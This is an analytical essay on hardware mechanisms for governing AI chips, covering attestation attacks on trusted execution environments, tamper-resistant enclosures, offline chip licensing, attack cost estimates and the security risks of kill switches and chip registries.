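*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's protected mode cannot operate without a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor. Someone checking the whole machine looks at two signed statements. The processor's covers the software in the virtual machine, and the accelerator's covers the accelerator itself.

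Chuang and colleagues could use Intel's key to sign a false statement that an unprotected machine was protected. They then presented a genuine Nvidia statement from a different computer as if it described their own. Both statements passed the check while the work ran without protection. The Nvidia statement passed because nothing reliably connected its signature to the machine running the work.

How much TEE.fail weakens a governance mechanism depends on which key the mechanism uses. A location check in which the accelerator signs the challenge with its own key still works, because that key stays in the accelerator. Training records are much more exposed. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on records that show an auditor which software and data a developer used. EQTY Lab's version relies on keys from both the processor and the accelerator. An owner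 who can forge the processor's part of the record could report an approved training run while carrying out a different one.

Newer accelerators only partly solve this. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted even in protected mode, while the later B100 encrypts both its memory and its links to other accelerators. The H100's memory is inside the chip's package, so a board that plugs into a memory slot can't reach it. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) still describes a check that combines Intel's statement with Nvidia's. A false statement from the Intel processor would undermine that check even if the accelerator were well protected.

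### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its protected virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. For the two earlier attacks, Intel pointed to its 2021 description of the technology and said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw.

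This is a reasonable position for commercial customers, who expect their cloud company to guard the building. But a regulator may suspect the cloud company itself, and would then be relying on these products under a threat model that their makers explicitly rejected.

Some newer Intel processors have a partial fix for Battering RAM, a mode that checks whether anyone has altered memory. Intel says this gives additional protection against that type of attack, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who reads memory traffic without changing it. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the encryption on current processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

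Some users of trusted execution environments have responded by checking that a machine is in a cloud company's data centre, or by planning to accept only listed processors in secure places. Checking the location helps little when the cloud company is the suspect, but a list can still help a regulator. Forged statements depend on the key of one particular processor, and the regulator would notice if thousands of servers appeared to share a processor. An owner would therefore have to extract a key from every listed processor it wanted to impersonate.

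### Certificates and seals

Better physical protection has existed for decades in the small devices that banks use to store cryptographic keys. The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical security:

- Level 1 requires production-quality parts but no special protection.
- Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as a seal or a coating that shows damage.
- Level 3 requires a strong casing, and the device must erase its keys if someone opens a cover.
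- Level 4 requires the device to detect a break-in from any direction, and to protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but their makers reveal little about how the protection works, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. A good casing also doesn't protect against flaws in the software. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM device by exploiting the commands it accepted, without opening it.

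Seals have a worse record. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 94 kinds of seal, including some that protected important sites, and learned to defeat all of them with quick, cheap methods.

Seals can still help protect AI chips, because a large owner would have to defeat so many of them. If one attempt in a hundred leaves a visible mark, an owner who opens and reseals 1,000 servers will leave about ten marks. Petrie and Aarne suggest layering several kinds of protection and adding round-the-clock video, which data centres usually already have. A seal on the server's lid would also help against Battering RAM, since the attacker has to open the server even if the attack itself leaves no trace. But technicians also open servers for repairs, so inspectors would need reliable records of who opened them and why.

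Seals are much weaker against an attack like TEE.fail if the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor. The owner then needs to open only one server, which could be a spare that no inspector has sealed.

### The flexHEG enclosure

The flexHEG proposal would give accelerators protection closer to FIPS level 4. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an enclosure that would contain the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor, which checks that the owner follows the rules. An attacker could no longer add a circuit board between the accelerator and its memory without breaking into the enclosure. The guarantee processor would also sign its own reports, so a stolen Intel key would not be enough to forge them.

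In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls, so the checks don't depend on the accelerator reporting its activity correctly. Because rival states would have to rely on the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result.

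Fine wires run through the walls of the enclosure, and breaking them changes their electrical properties, which sets off an alarm. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working if the owner cuts the power. When the sensors detect tampering, the device can erase its keys, which is enough to protect secrets, or permanently disable the accelerator, for example by releasing a stored electrical charge into critical components. Engineers could add the stored charge mechanism to existing designs, but special memory cells that make the whole chip inoperable would have to be part of the chip from the start.

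A cheaper design needs no battery because it derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so breaking the enclosure destroys the key. The accelerator would need this key to decrypt its firmware. But an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy could use it on every chip, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy.

Heat makes an AI chip harder to protect from physical tampering than a bank's keys. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or coolant through, or conduct heat through its walls, without giving an attacker a way in.

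A larger enclosure, such as one around a standard rack of 72 accelerators, would be quicker to design, but repairs would also be a problem because ideally nobody would ever open it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a 72-chip enclosure could have up to 11 hardware faults a year. Not every fault needs a repair, and designers could include spare accelerators, but a rack that nobody can service would still lose capacity over time.

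Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027. By their estimates, a version built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier development. Retrofitting existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker might find the added parts easier to separate from the chip.

### What an attack costs per chip

The cost inequality shows why these design choices matter. Without the risk of detection, an attacker pays F/N + c per chip, where F/N is the chip's share of the development cost and c is the cost of applying the attack to it. The table uses an illustrative development cost of $50 million to compare an attack that costs a further $5,000 per chip with a break-once attack that costs almost nothing to repeat.

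| Chips | Per-chip attack | Break-once attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $505,000 each | $500,000 each |
| 10,000 | $10,000 each | $5,000 each |
| 100,000 | $5,500 each | $500 each |

For a small owner, the type of attack hardly matters because the development cost is prohibitive either way. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the break-once attack costs one-eleventh as much as the attack that costs $5,000 per chip. Smugglers' customers have paid roughly $10,000 to $27,000 extra per chip. If freeing a chip from a control were worth the same, the $5,000-per-chip attack would pay for itself at between about 2,300 and 10,000 chips.

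A cheap published attack greatly reduces the cost per chip. Equipment costing $1,000 comes to ten cents per chip when spread over 10,000 chips. The labour would cost more, but even a small dealer could afford it.

The number of accelerators in an enclosure affects c, the attacker's cost per chip. If defeating the enclosure costs $5,000, the attacker pays $5,000 per chip when it holds one accelerator and about $70 per chip when it holds 72. A larger enclosure therefore needs much stronger walls to provide the same protection.

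These numbers also help in judging whether a state could afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari, who gives no cost figures, thinks it could not, and Petrie and Aarne disagree.

Suppose a laboratory team costs $5,000 a day and can free one chip a day. 100 such teams could then free 10,000 chips in 100 days for $100 million, including development. That is a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for its most capable class of attacker. If each chip takes 100 days instead, the same job costs about $5 billion and needs 100 times as many teams to finish in a comparable time. In that case, Ansari would be right for almost any state.

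So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly a practised team can work, and neither side offers a measurement. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the cost per device is hard to estimate. A government could measure a team's speed by paying a laboratory to defeat twenty enclosures and timing the last few, which would be more informative than testing whether it could defeat one. There is reason to be cautious about Ansari's view, because the accepted price of the equipment for memory-bus attacks turned out to be at least 170 times too high.

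A tamper response would help the defender even against a fast team. If half of all attempts destroy a $30,000 accelerator, each freed chip costs the attacker $40,000, excluding development costs. A state could afford that, but it would also lose half its fleet, and export controls might prevent it from buying replacements.

### What counts as secure enough

Demands on governance hardware have become less absolute. The original flexHEG concept, from 2024, relied on devices alone to check compliance. Those devices could not have any workable bypass, because a single one would defeat the whole scheme unnoticed. Ansari reports that by April 2025 the concept's developers thought this version was "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

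The 2025 proposal still contains both standards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says the enclosures must resist even highly motivated states. Petrie and Aarne, in the technical part of the same series, concede that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures" and settle for "secure enough", meaning that circumvention should cost most attackers more than they gain.

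Ansari accepts that cost standard for companies and other non-state attackers, but asks only for tamper evidence against states. This follows the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating at nuclear sites but cannot physically prevent it. Detecting tampering is a more realistic aim than preventing it, but it depends on inspectors being able to get in and on the state still caring what they find.

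Any of these protections is strong enough against a careless owner. The risk is that ordinary maintenance will break a seal or trigger a response that permanently disables a chip.

The 2025 attacks weaken the case for using existing trusted execution environments in domestic regulation. Petrie and Aarne thought software backed by these environments might be secure enough for that purpose, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. That seemed sound at the time, but one or two trusted engineers could carry out TEE.fail on a spare server, which leaves few potential whistleblowers. A regulator could still use these environments if it listed the permitted processors, sealed the servers and made unannounced visits, but the signed statements alone are no longer good evidence when a company has a reason to lie.

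Tamper evidence can deter a state only while it wants to stay in an agreement. Once it no longer does, protection depends on how much an attack costs and how the chip responds to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that early versions may have to compromise on security. A state that has openly left the agreement is the attacker most likely to benefit from those compromises.

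## Chips that stop working when their licence expires

Unlike seals and tamper responses, which matter only once somebody attacks the hardware, offline licensing also works on a chip that nobody has touched. The chip stops running unless it keeps receiving new licences, so a regulator can shut down a diverted chip without finding it, by withholding those licences.

### How a licence works

A licence in this sense is a small signed file. Getting one takes five steps:

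1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and the owner sends it to the regulator.
2. If the regulator approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce and a set amount of use.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature against the regulator's public key and confirms that the nonce matches.
4. The chip adds the licensed amount to its allowance, then subtracts from the allowance as it works.
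5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

The nonce stops an owner from loading the same licence twice. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any licence issued to a million chips over five years at about 10⁻²⁵. (Its own inputs give a tenth of that, which makes no practical difference.)

The method is called offline because the chip itself needs no network connection. Petrie (2024) suggests in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that the owner of an isolated data centre could request licences by email or through a web portal.

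The allowance measures a chip's use rather than calendar time. Petrie chose to count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week of continuous work at 1.7 GHz. A "90-day licence" therefore lasts 90 days if the chip runs continuously, and longer otherwise. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a licence should be, since a smaller one gives the regulator tighter control but makes the owner renew more often.

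### Fail-open and fail-closed

A fail-closed device stops working when a check fails or cannot take place, while a fail-open device keeps working. The Chip Security Act would create a fail-open system, because a chip that failed its location check would keep running.

A regulator could instead leave chips running and send an "off" command to any that went missing. That would also be fail-open, because a chip never receives the command if its owner unplugs the network cable. A fail-closed design is needed to constrain an owner who is willing to disconnect, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless somebody keeps signalling that it may continue. If the owner cuts the network, no new licences can arrive, and the chip stops working when its current licence expires.

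Chips that stop working when their licence expires also harm honest owners. If 10,000 chips missed a location check because of repairs or network faults, a fail-closed system would switch them all off, while a fail-open one would only give the regulator more cases to investigate.

### RAND's version and the firmware version

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, proposed that a chip drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. According to Ansari, the report compared this to Intel On Demand, a product that lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already own. CNAS (2024) proposed a similar scheme using a dedicated security module and periodic licence keys from the manufacturer or a regulator.

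If chips fall back to 1% of their computing power when their licence expires, a few of them are harmless, but 100,000 together match 1,000 chips at full power. That exceeds the threshold of about 750 chips in the American rule on remote access. The owner would have to power all 100,000 chips to get that much computing power, but a strict regulator would probably still prefer that expired chips stop working entirely.

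The H100 already counts its operations, and new logic could compare that count with a licensed maximum. But Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest approach against an adversary, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. The RAND report conceded that the chip's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". These features make evasion more expensive, but RAND wanted more research before anyone relied on such a mechanism in a chip that an adversary holds.

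Petrie's 2024 design is an attempt to get licensing working quickly, through a firmware update. Each licence contains an allowance, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The chip records the highest number it has used and rejects anything lower, so this version doesn't need a nonce. It does need several hardware features:

| Hardware feature | What it does for licensing | Importance |
|---|---|---|
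| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops the owner from loading altered firmware, or an older version with no licence check | High |
| Memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't easily change | Stores the chip's identity and a record of used licences | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
| Attestation of the firmware version and licence use | Shows that the owner has installed the update and isn't hoarding licences | Medium |
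| Several usage meters | Lets the chip compare readings and notice tampering | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper proofing | Reveals a physical attack at inspection, or destroys the chip during one | Medium |

According to Nvidia's product brief, the H100 has the first feature. Petrie infers that it must also have the second, because rollback protection has to store a version number somewhere safe. It is less clear how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses that the chip has tens or hundreds of unused fuses, each of which it can burn once. If every licence burns one fuse, five years of 90-day licences would use about 20, but weekly licences would use about 260, which might be more than the chip has left. Losing power also ends the current licence, so every restart requires a new licence and burns another fuse.

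Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. The design should stop smugglers, thieves and other owners who lack the regulator's approval and can't attack the hardware. He concedes that physical attacks would work, but thinks they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of small off-switches

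The firmware version has single points of failure, such as the one check that decides whether a licence is valid. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing that check with thousands of independent "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block generates its own nonces, verifies its own licences and controls a small but necessary operation, such as routing data. Without a valid licence, the block stops that operation and the chip's results become useless.

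A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here has to succeed with every edit. If an attacker edits 10,000 blocks one at a time, and each edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip, about one chip in 22,000 survives. Petrie proposes placing the security circuits right next to the ones they control, which would make such accidents more likely.

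Redundancy doesn't help against a flaw that every block shares. If the licence check had a flaw, all 10,000 copies on each chip would have it, and an attacker who found it could probably exploit them all in the same way. The paper therefore recommends mixing several designs on one chip.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and power measurement. Power measurement matters less for the main design, which stores only the regulator's public key and so has no secret to reveal. Voltage attacks are a more serious concern, but the chip has room for added protection, since blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the H100's transistors.

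The main attacker in the paper is a secret project outside government, with $1 billion and expert staff, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips covertly. It has the budget of RAND's most capable class of attacker but not a state's legal powers. Petrie includes a state that openly attacks chips it possesses only as the "ambitious" threat model, and he doesn't claim that the design would certainly stop it. He also concedes that outsiders could trust the blocks only after a detailed investigation of their design, manufacture and keys. Ansari, citing other researchers, notes that on-chip mechanisms of this kind have no working prototypes.

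### How long seized chips keep running

When a regulator stops issuing licences, chips keep working until their current licences expire. Suppose a government seizes 100,000 chips with 90-day licences, their renewal dates were evenly spread, and each owner had renewed on the day of expiry. The chips would have between 0 and 90 days left, or 45 on average, giving the government 4.5 million chip-days of computing.

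If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, 4.5 million chip-days allow about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5. The government would lose about 1,100 chips a day and have to plan around a shrinking cluster, but with 90-day licences it could still finish training a frontier model.

No sensible owner would wait until the last day to renew. If every owner renews 30 days before expiry, the issuer can be out of action for anything up to 30 days without stopping a single chip. But in both of Petrie's designs a new licence adds to the allowance that remains, so every chip has 30 more days in hand at the time of the seizure. For N chips with a licence term of L days, renewed b days early:

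chip-days after seizure = N × (L/2 + b)

| Licence term | Renewed before expiry | Average use left per chip | Use left on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0 days | 45 days | 4.5 million chip-days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 75 days | 7.5 million chip-days |
| 7 days | 0 days | 3.5 days | 350,000 chip-days |
| 7 days | 3 days | 6.5 days | 650,000 chip-days |

With weekly licences and a three-day margin, the seized chips could still perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore a broken connection or carry the licence files by hand. That would suit a staffed data centre better than a remote one.

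A government that planned ahead could get more chip-days than these averages by renewing every licence just before the seizure. With 90-day licences, it would start with 9 million chip-days, or more if it had also hoarded spare licences. To prevent this, the regulator would have to refuse early renewals or, as Petrie suggests, demand proof that a chip had used its previous licences before sending more.

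All these figures assume that the chips stay switched on. In the 2025 design, the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so chips that a smuggler unplugs and ships abroad arrive with no allowance. In the firmware version, they could still have unused licences in storage. The reset also means that after a blackout an honest owner would need new licences for every chip at once, and the 30-day margin would not help if the issuer was also down.

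### What happened to copy protection

Security engineer Rohlf (2024) considers hardware licensing very similar to DRM, the digital locks that publishers put on films, music and games. Game consoles are the closest comparison, because a console is a computer meant to run only software its maker has signed, and the person who wants to run something else has the console at home.

Owners have repeatedly broken these locks. Microsoft released the first Xbox in November 2001, and about six months later a student at MIT had read a secret key from the connection between two of its chips. The PlayStation 3's lock held for about four years, until hackers showed in December 2010 that Sony had reused a number in its signatures that should have been random each time, which let anyone calculate the company's private key. The Nintendo Switch's lock held for thirteen months, until researchers published a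 flaw in the permanent startup code of its Nvidia processor. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold.

Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021 is also discouraging. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners had software that bypassed it on most of the others. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build, since a licence check doesn't have to recognise what the chip is computing. But he warns that one faulty but properly signed firmware release could remove the licence requirement from any chip whose owner declined later updates.

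Rohlf concludes that an export-control mechanism would have to be "near perfect" to have long-term value. He accepts that the iPhone's security processor has largely resisted attack, but argues that an adversary would invest far more in escaping export controls than anyone spends on unlocking a phone. The original flexHEG concept, set out in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was similarly strict.

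The usual reply is that a lock can be useful enough if it delays attackers and raises their costs. A lock as durable as the PlayStation 3's would outlast the three years or so that an accelerator may stay in use, though one like the Switch's would not. The PlayStation 3's four years may also overstate how strong its lock was. The hackers argued that few people had seriously tried to break it until 2010, when Sony removed an option that had let owners run Linux, so the delay partly reflected a lack of motive. Owners of unlicensed accelerators would have a motive to break the lock from the first day.

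In other ways, an AI company is worse placed than a hobbyist who hacks consoles. The hobbyist needs to unlock only one console, can ask for help on public forums and gains a reputation by publishing the method. The company has to unlock thousands of chips, keep them running reliably and keep the work secret.

Rohlf's position is also closer to the cost argument than "near perfect" suggests. He wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, and his example of a bad outcome is a single software flaw that unlocks them all. A design that could be defeated only by slow, expensive work on each chip would meet that condition. Game consoles mostly failed it, because one published attack usually worked on every console of the same model.

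### Whom a licence would stop

A careless owner who lets a licence lapse finds out when the chips slow down, and then has good reason to renew. Even the firmware version would be strong enough for this owner. A badly run scheme could easily harm the owner more than the owner's neglect would have harmed anyone else, so the regulator needs to provide early warnings, automatic renewal and a reliable issuing service.

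Licensing would also make smuggling much harder for a motivated company. A smuggler could still lie to obtain licences, just as Company-1 allegedly lied about who would use the servers. But it would have to keep lying for as long as the chips ran, and one inspection that found an empty rack could end its supply of licences. A licence that also required a valid location check would be harder to obtain by fraud.

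However, a company gains more by defeating a licence check than a location check, because an unlicensed chip is nearly worthless and defeating the check restores its full value. For a $30,000 accelerator, an attack that cost $50 million to develop and $5,000 per chip to apply would pay for itself after 2,000 chips. The firmware version would probably stop most companies with fewer chips than that, unless someone found a cheap attack and sold it.

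If a covert state unlocks chips it has declared, they no longer need licences, and the regulator will wonder why the state has stopped requesting them. The state could keep requesting licences for show, or it could report some chips as lost and unlock only those. Its easiest option may be to leave the chips locked, obtain licences through the normal process and use the chips for something it has promised not to do. A basic licence limits how much a chip computes but doesn't show what it computes. The 2025 paper suggests that later versions could approve only particular workloads, which would require considerably more work.

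The firmware version is weak against covert unlocking because a state laboratory could probably defeat it on a modest number of chips. The embedded blocks are more promising because Petrie designed them for an attacker with a similar budget. But a state that helped manufacture the chip might have planted a weakness in the blocks, and a state that had stolen the issuer's signing key could write its own licences.

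A state acting openly, with thousands of experts and years to work, would almost certainly break the firmware version, perhaps before the last licences ran out. Nobody knows how long the embedded blocks would last. One variant is designed to withstand a state that has secretly learned to break standard cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the regulator, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After five years the attacker would have seen about half of the bits. Petrie estimates that it would then need about a year of guessing to forge a licence, because the block makes it wait between attempts.

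Even so, the design can only delay an attacker. How much the delay matters depends on how fast everyone else is adding chips. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and a state took two years to unlock its fleet, the fleet's share of the total would fall by about four-fifths. That is a real loss to a state in a race, but it matters less to a state that wants to train one dangerous model and needs only a fixed amount of computing.

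### Chips without the feature

None of this affects a chip that has no licence check. Rohlf points out that an adversary will use chips without the mechanism unless every chip covered by the export controls has it. Smugglers have already brought many such unrestricted chips into China, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of them grows with every month of delay.

A firmware update could add the licence requirement to some chips already in use. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or make it a condition for buying more chips under favourable export terms or for keeping a warranty. Owners would also have to advance the counter that blocks older firmware, which attestation could confirm. Large cloud companies would probably comply, because they want new chips and want to keep their warranties. An owner in China with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose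 and would not install the update.

The embedded blocks can't be added to an existing chip. If every new Nvidia chip had them and total computing power kept doubling every ten months, older chips would make up half of the total after ten months and about 8% after three years. That falling share is reassuring if the aim is to control the frontier, but 100,000 older chips could still do as much computing as before until they wore out.

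### The licensing bill planned for 2027

Representative Bill Foster wants to go beyond the Chip Security Act. According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. In 2025, Reuters reported that he was planning a similar bill, which would direct regulators to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

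Foster is a Democrat, and his party will control both houses of the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and describes support from both parties for stricter chip controls. The Democrats would still need Republican votes in both houses to override a presidential veto.

A chip that checked its licence only at startup could run indefinitely if its owner never switched it off, and a check that relied on a network connection would miss a chip that never connected. To constrain an owner who disconnects the chip from the network, the bill would have to require the chip to stop when its licence expires, even while it is running. The bill would also need rules for chips already sold, because people could otherwise use those instead of the new models.

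## Governance features as openings for other attackers

An owner who renews every licence and answers every location check has no reason to attack the hardware. But someone else, such as a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or the government that runs the scheme, could turn the governance feature against that owner.

### What an attacker could take over

| Part of the scheme | Who would want it | Harm to an honest owner |
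|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Intelligence services | Firmware that spies on the chip's work or ruins the chip |
| Update channel | Intelligence services, criminals | The same harm to many owners at once |
| Licence server | Criminals seeking a ransom, a state preparing for war | Chips stop as their licences run out |
| Location records | Foreign militaries, thieves | Exposure of secret sites and of who owns how many chips |
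| Disable function | A hostile state, or the government that controls it | Loss of a country's data centres |

The first two risks exist already, because Nvidia signs and distributes firmware today. In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which were for Windows programs rather than chip firmware, and attackers used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. An attacker may not need the signing key. In the SolarWinds case of 2020, Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into a product before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the result. Governance could make this worse by making updates compulsory. Owners can now wait a few weeks to see whether an update causes trouble for others, but a rule requiring prompt installation would remove that protection.

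Stealing the key that signs licences would mainly help smugglers, since the thief could only use it to issue more licences. To hurt honest owners, an attacker has to stop the issuer from signing, either by knocking its server offline or by destroying the key. If 100,000 accelerators that rent for $2 an hour each all stopped for lack of licences, their owners would lose $4.8 million a day, and criminals could demand a large ransom. Backup copies would make the key harder to destroy but easier to steal.

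The replies to a timed location check reveal little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that they would not even show a chip's exact location. A registry of chips is much more sensitive. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every exported AI chip it covers. A spy who copied that record could learn which foreign ministries and laboratories had bought chips without contacting any of them. Hoefer warns that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations", an objection that applies more strongly to a registry than to timed replies.

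A disable function could do the most damage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that people could die if chips used in health care or critical infrastructure stopped without a backup. Nvidia points out that its processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. But Huizenga's amendment covers only data-centre chips. Even if a later law required a kill switch in those chips, a scanner with its own processor would keep working. A hospital might still depend on a distant data centre for other services.

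### The dispute over backdoors

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

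That is not evidence that the H20 contained such technology. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote control. It adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator's suspicion still had some basis, because the Senate's 2025 version of the Chip Security Act told officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For a Chinese owner, the attacker in this threat model is the American government, so a promise that only American officials could use the feature would not be reassuring.

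Nvidia went further within a week. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the statement to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. His main technical argument is that good security relies on several layers of protection, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

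This is a strong argument against remote disabling, although Nvidia's signing key is already a single point of failure for firmware. It is a weak argument against location checks, and Reber makes an exception for optional software that the user controls. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade group, objected to a different feature, the "workload verification methods" that a later version of the Chip Security Act raised as a possibility. These methods would check what a chip is computing. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn argues that even alluding to such a requirement would drive away foreign customers, and that Chinese companies would advertise their products as tracking-free.

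Flynn's argument is mostly about sales, since he calls the allies' existing worries about American technology "unfounded". But workload checks would also create a real security problem, because reports on what customers were computing could contain trade secrets, and anyone who broke into the government's files could read them. Huizenga's June 2026 text contains no workload requirement. TechNet, another American industry group, raised the related problem of other countries' data laws. The amendment would make the Commerce Department explain how its rules could work where such laws apply.

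### Clipper, Athens and Salt Typhoon

Opponents of chip controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. During a call, the sending chip also transmitted a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if this field passed a check.

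In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the check was too weak. It was only 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A prototype card that used the same scheme took 38 milliseconds per attempt, so it needed about 42 minutes on average to find a field that passed. Investigators who tapped the call would then receive a useless field, while the callers kept their strong encryption.

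The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes this flaw in the Clipper chip as one that "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", but Blaze's method let users escape surveillance and did not let outsiders listen in. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners can defeat a control than that third parties can exploit one. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, which also shows that customers may reject such a product. The chip's central store of keys would have been an obvious target, and a licence issuer's key would be one too.

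The Athens case of 2004 and 2005 is much closer to what Nvidia fears. Intruders altered the software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had built in wiretapping functions for police use. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explained in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that Vodafone had received these functions in a software upgrade but had not bought the separate program for ordering and recording taps. The intruders used the dormant functions directly, so Vodafone had no record of the taps. Ericsson found the rogue code only after an update by the intruders interfered with text messages.

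A disable function that a manufacturer installed and a government promised not to use would carry a similar risk. An intruder would only have to reach the existing code for stopping the chips. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a chip that checks signatures should refuse the kind of unauthorised changes that the exchanges accepted, so an attacker would need a stolen key or a firmware flaw. A simple location check has no wiretap or off switch for an attacker to activate.

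Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government has linked to China, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

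The hackers got this information from the companies' systems, without breaking into each target's phone. A chip registry or licence server would be exposed in the same way, however well engineers had protected the chips. The comparison fits the registry best, because copying its data is itself the harm. To stop chips from running, intruders would have to break into the licence server and also disrupt it.

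### Which replies hold

Supporters of location checks reply that a check can run without interfering with the chip's work. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, it would run separately from the computation, and a chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it. This reply is convincing, because an attacker who took over every landmark server could learn roughly where the chips were but couldn't switch them off. Designers would still need to keep location replies distinct from the chip's other signed statements. Otherwise an attacker might disguise a false statement as a random challenge and get the chip to sign it.

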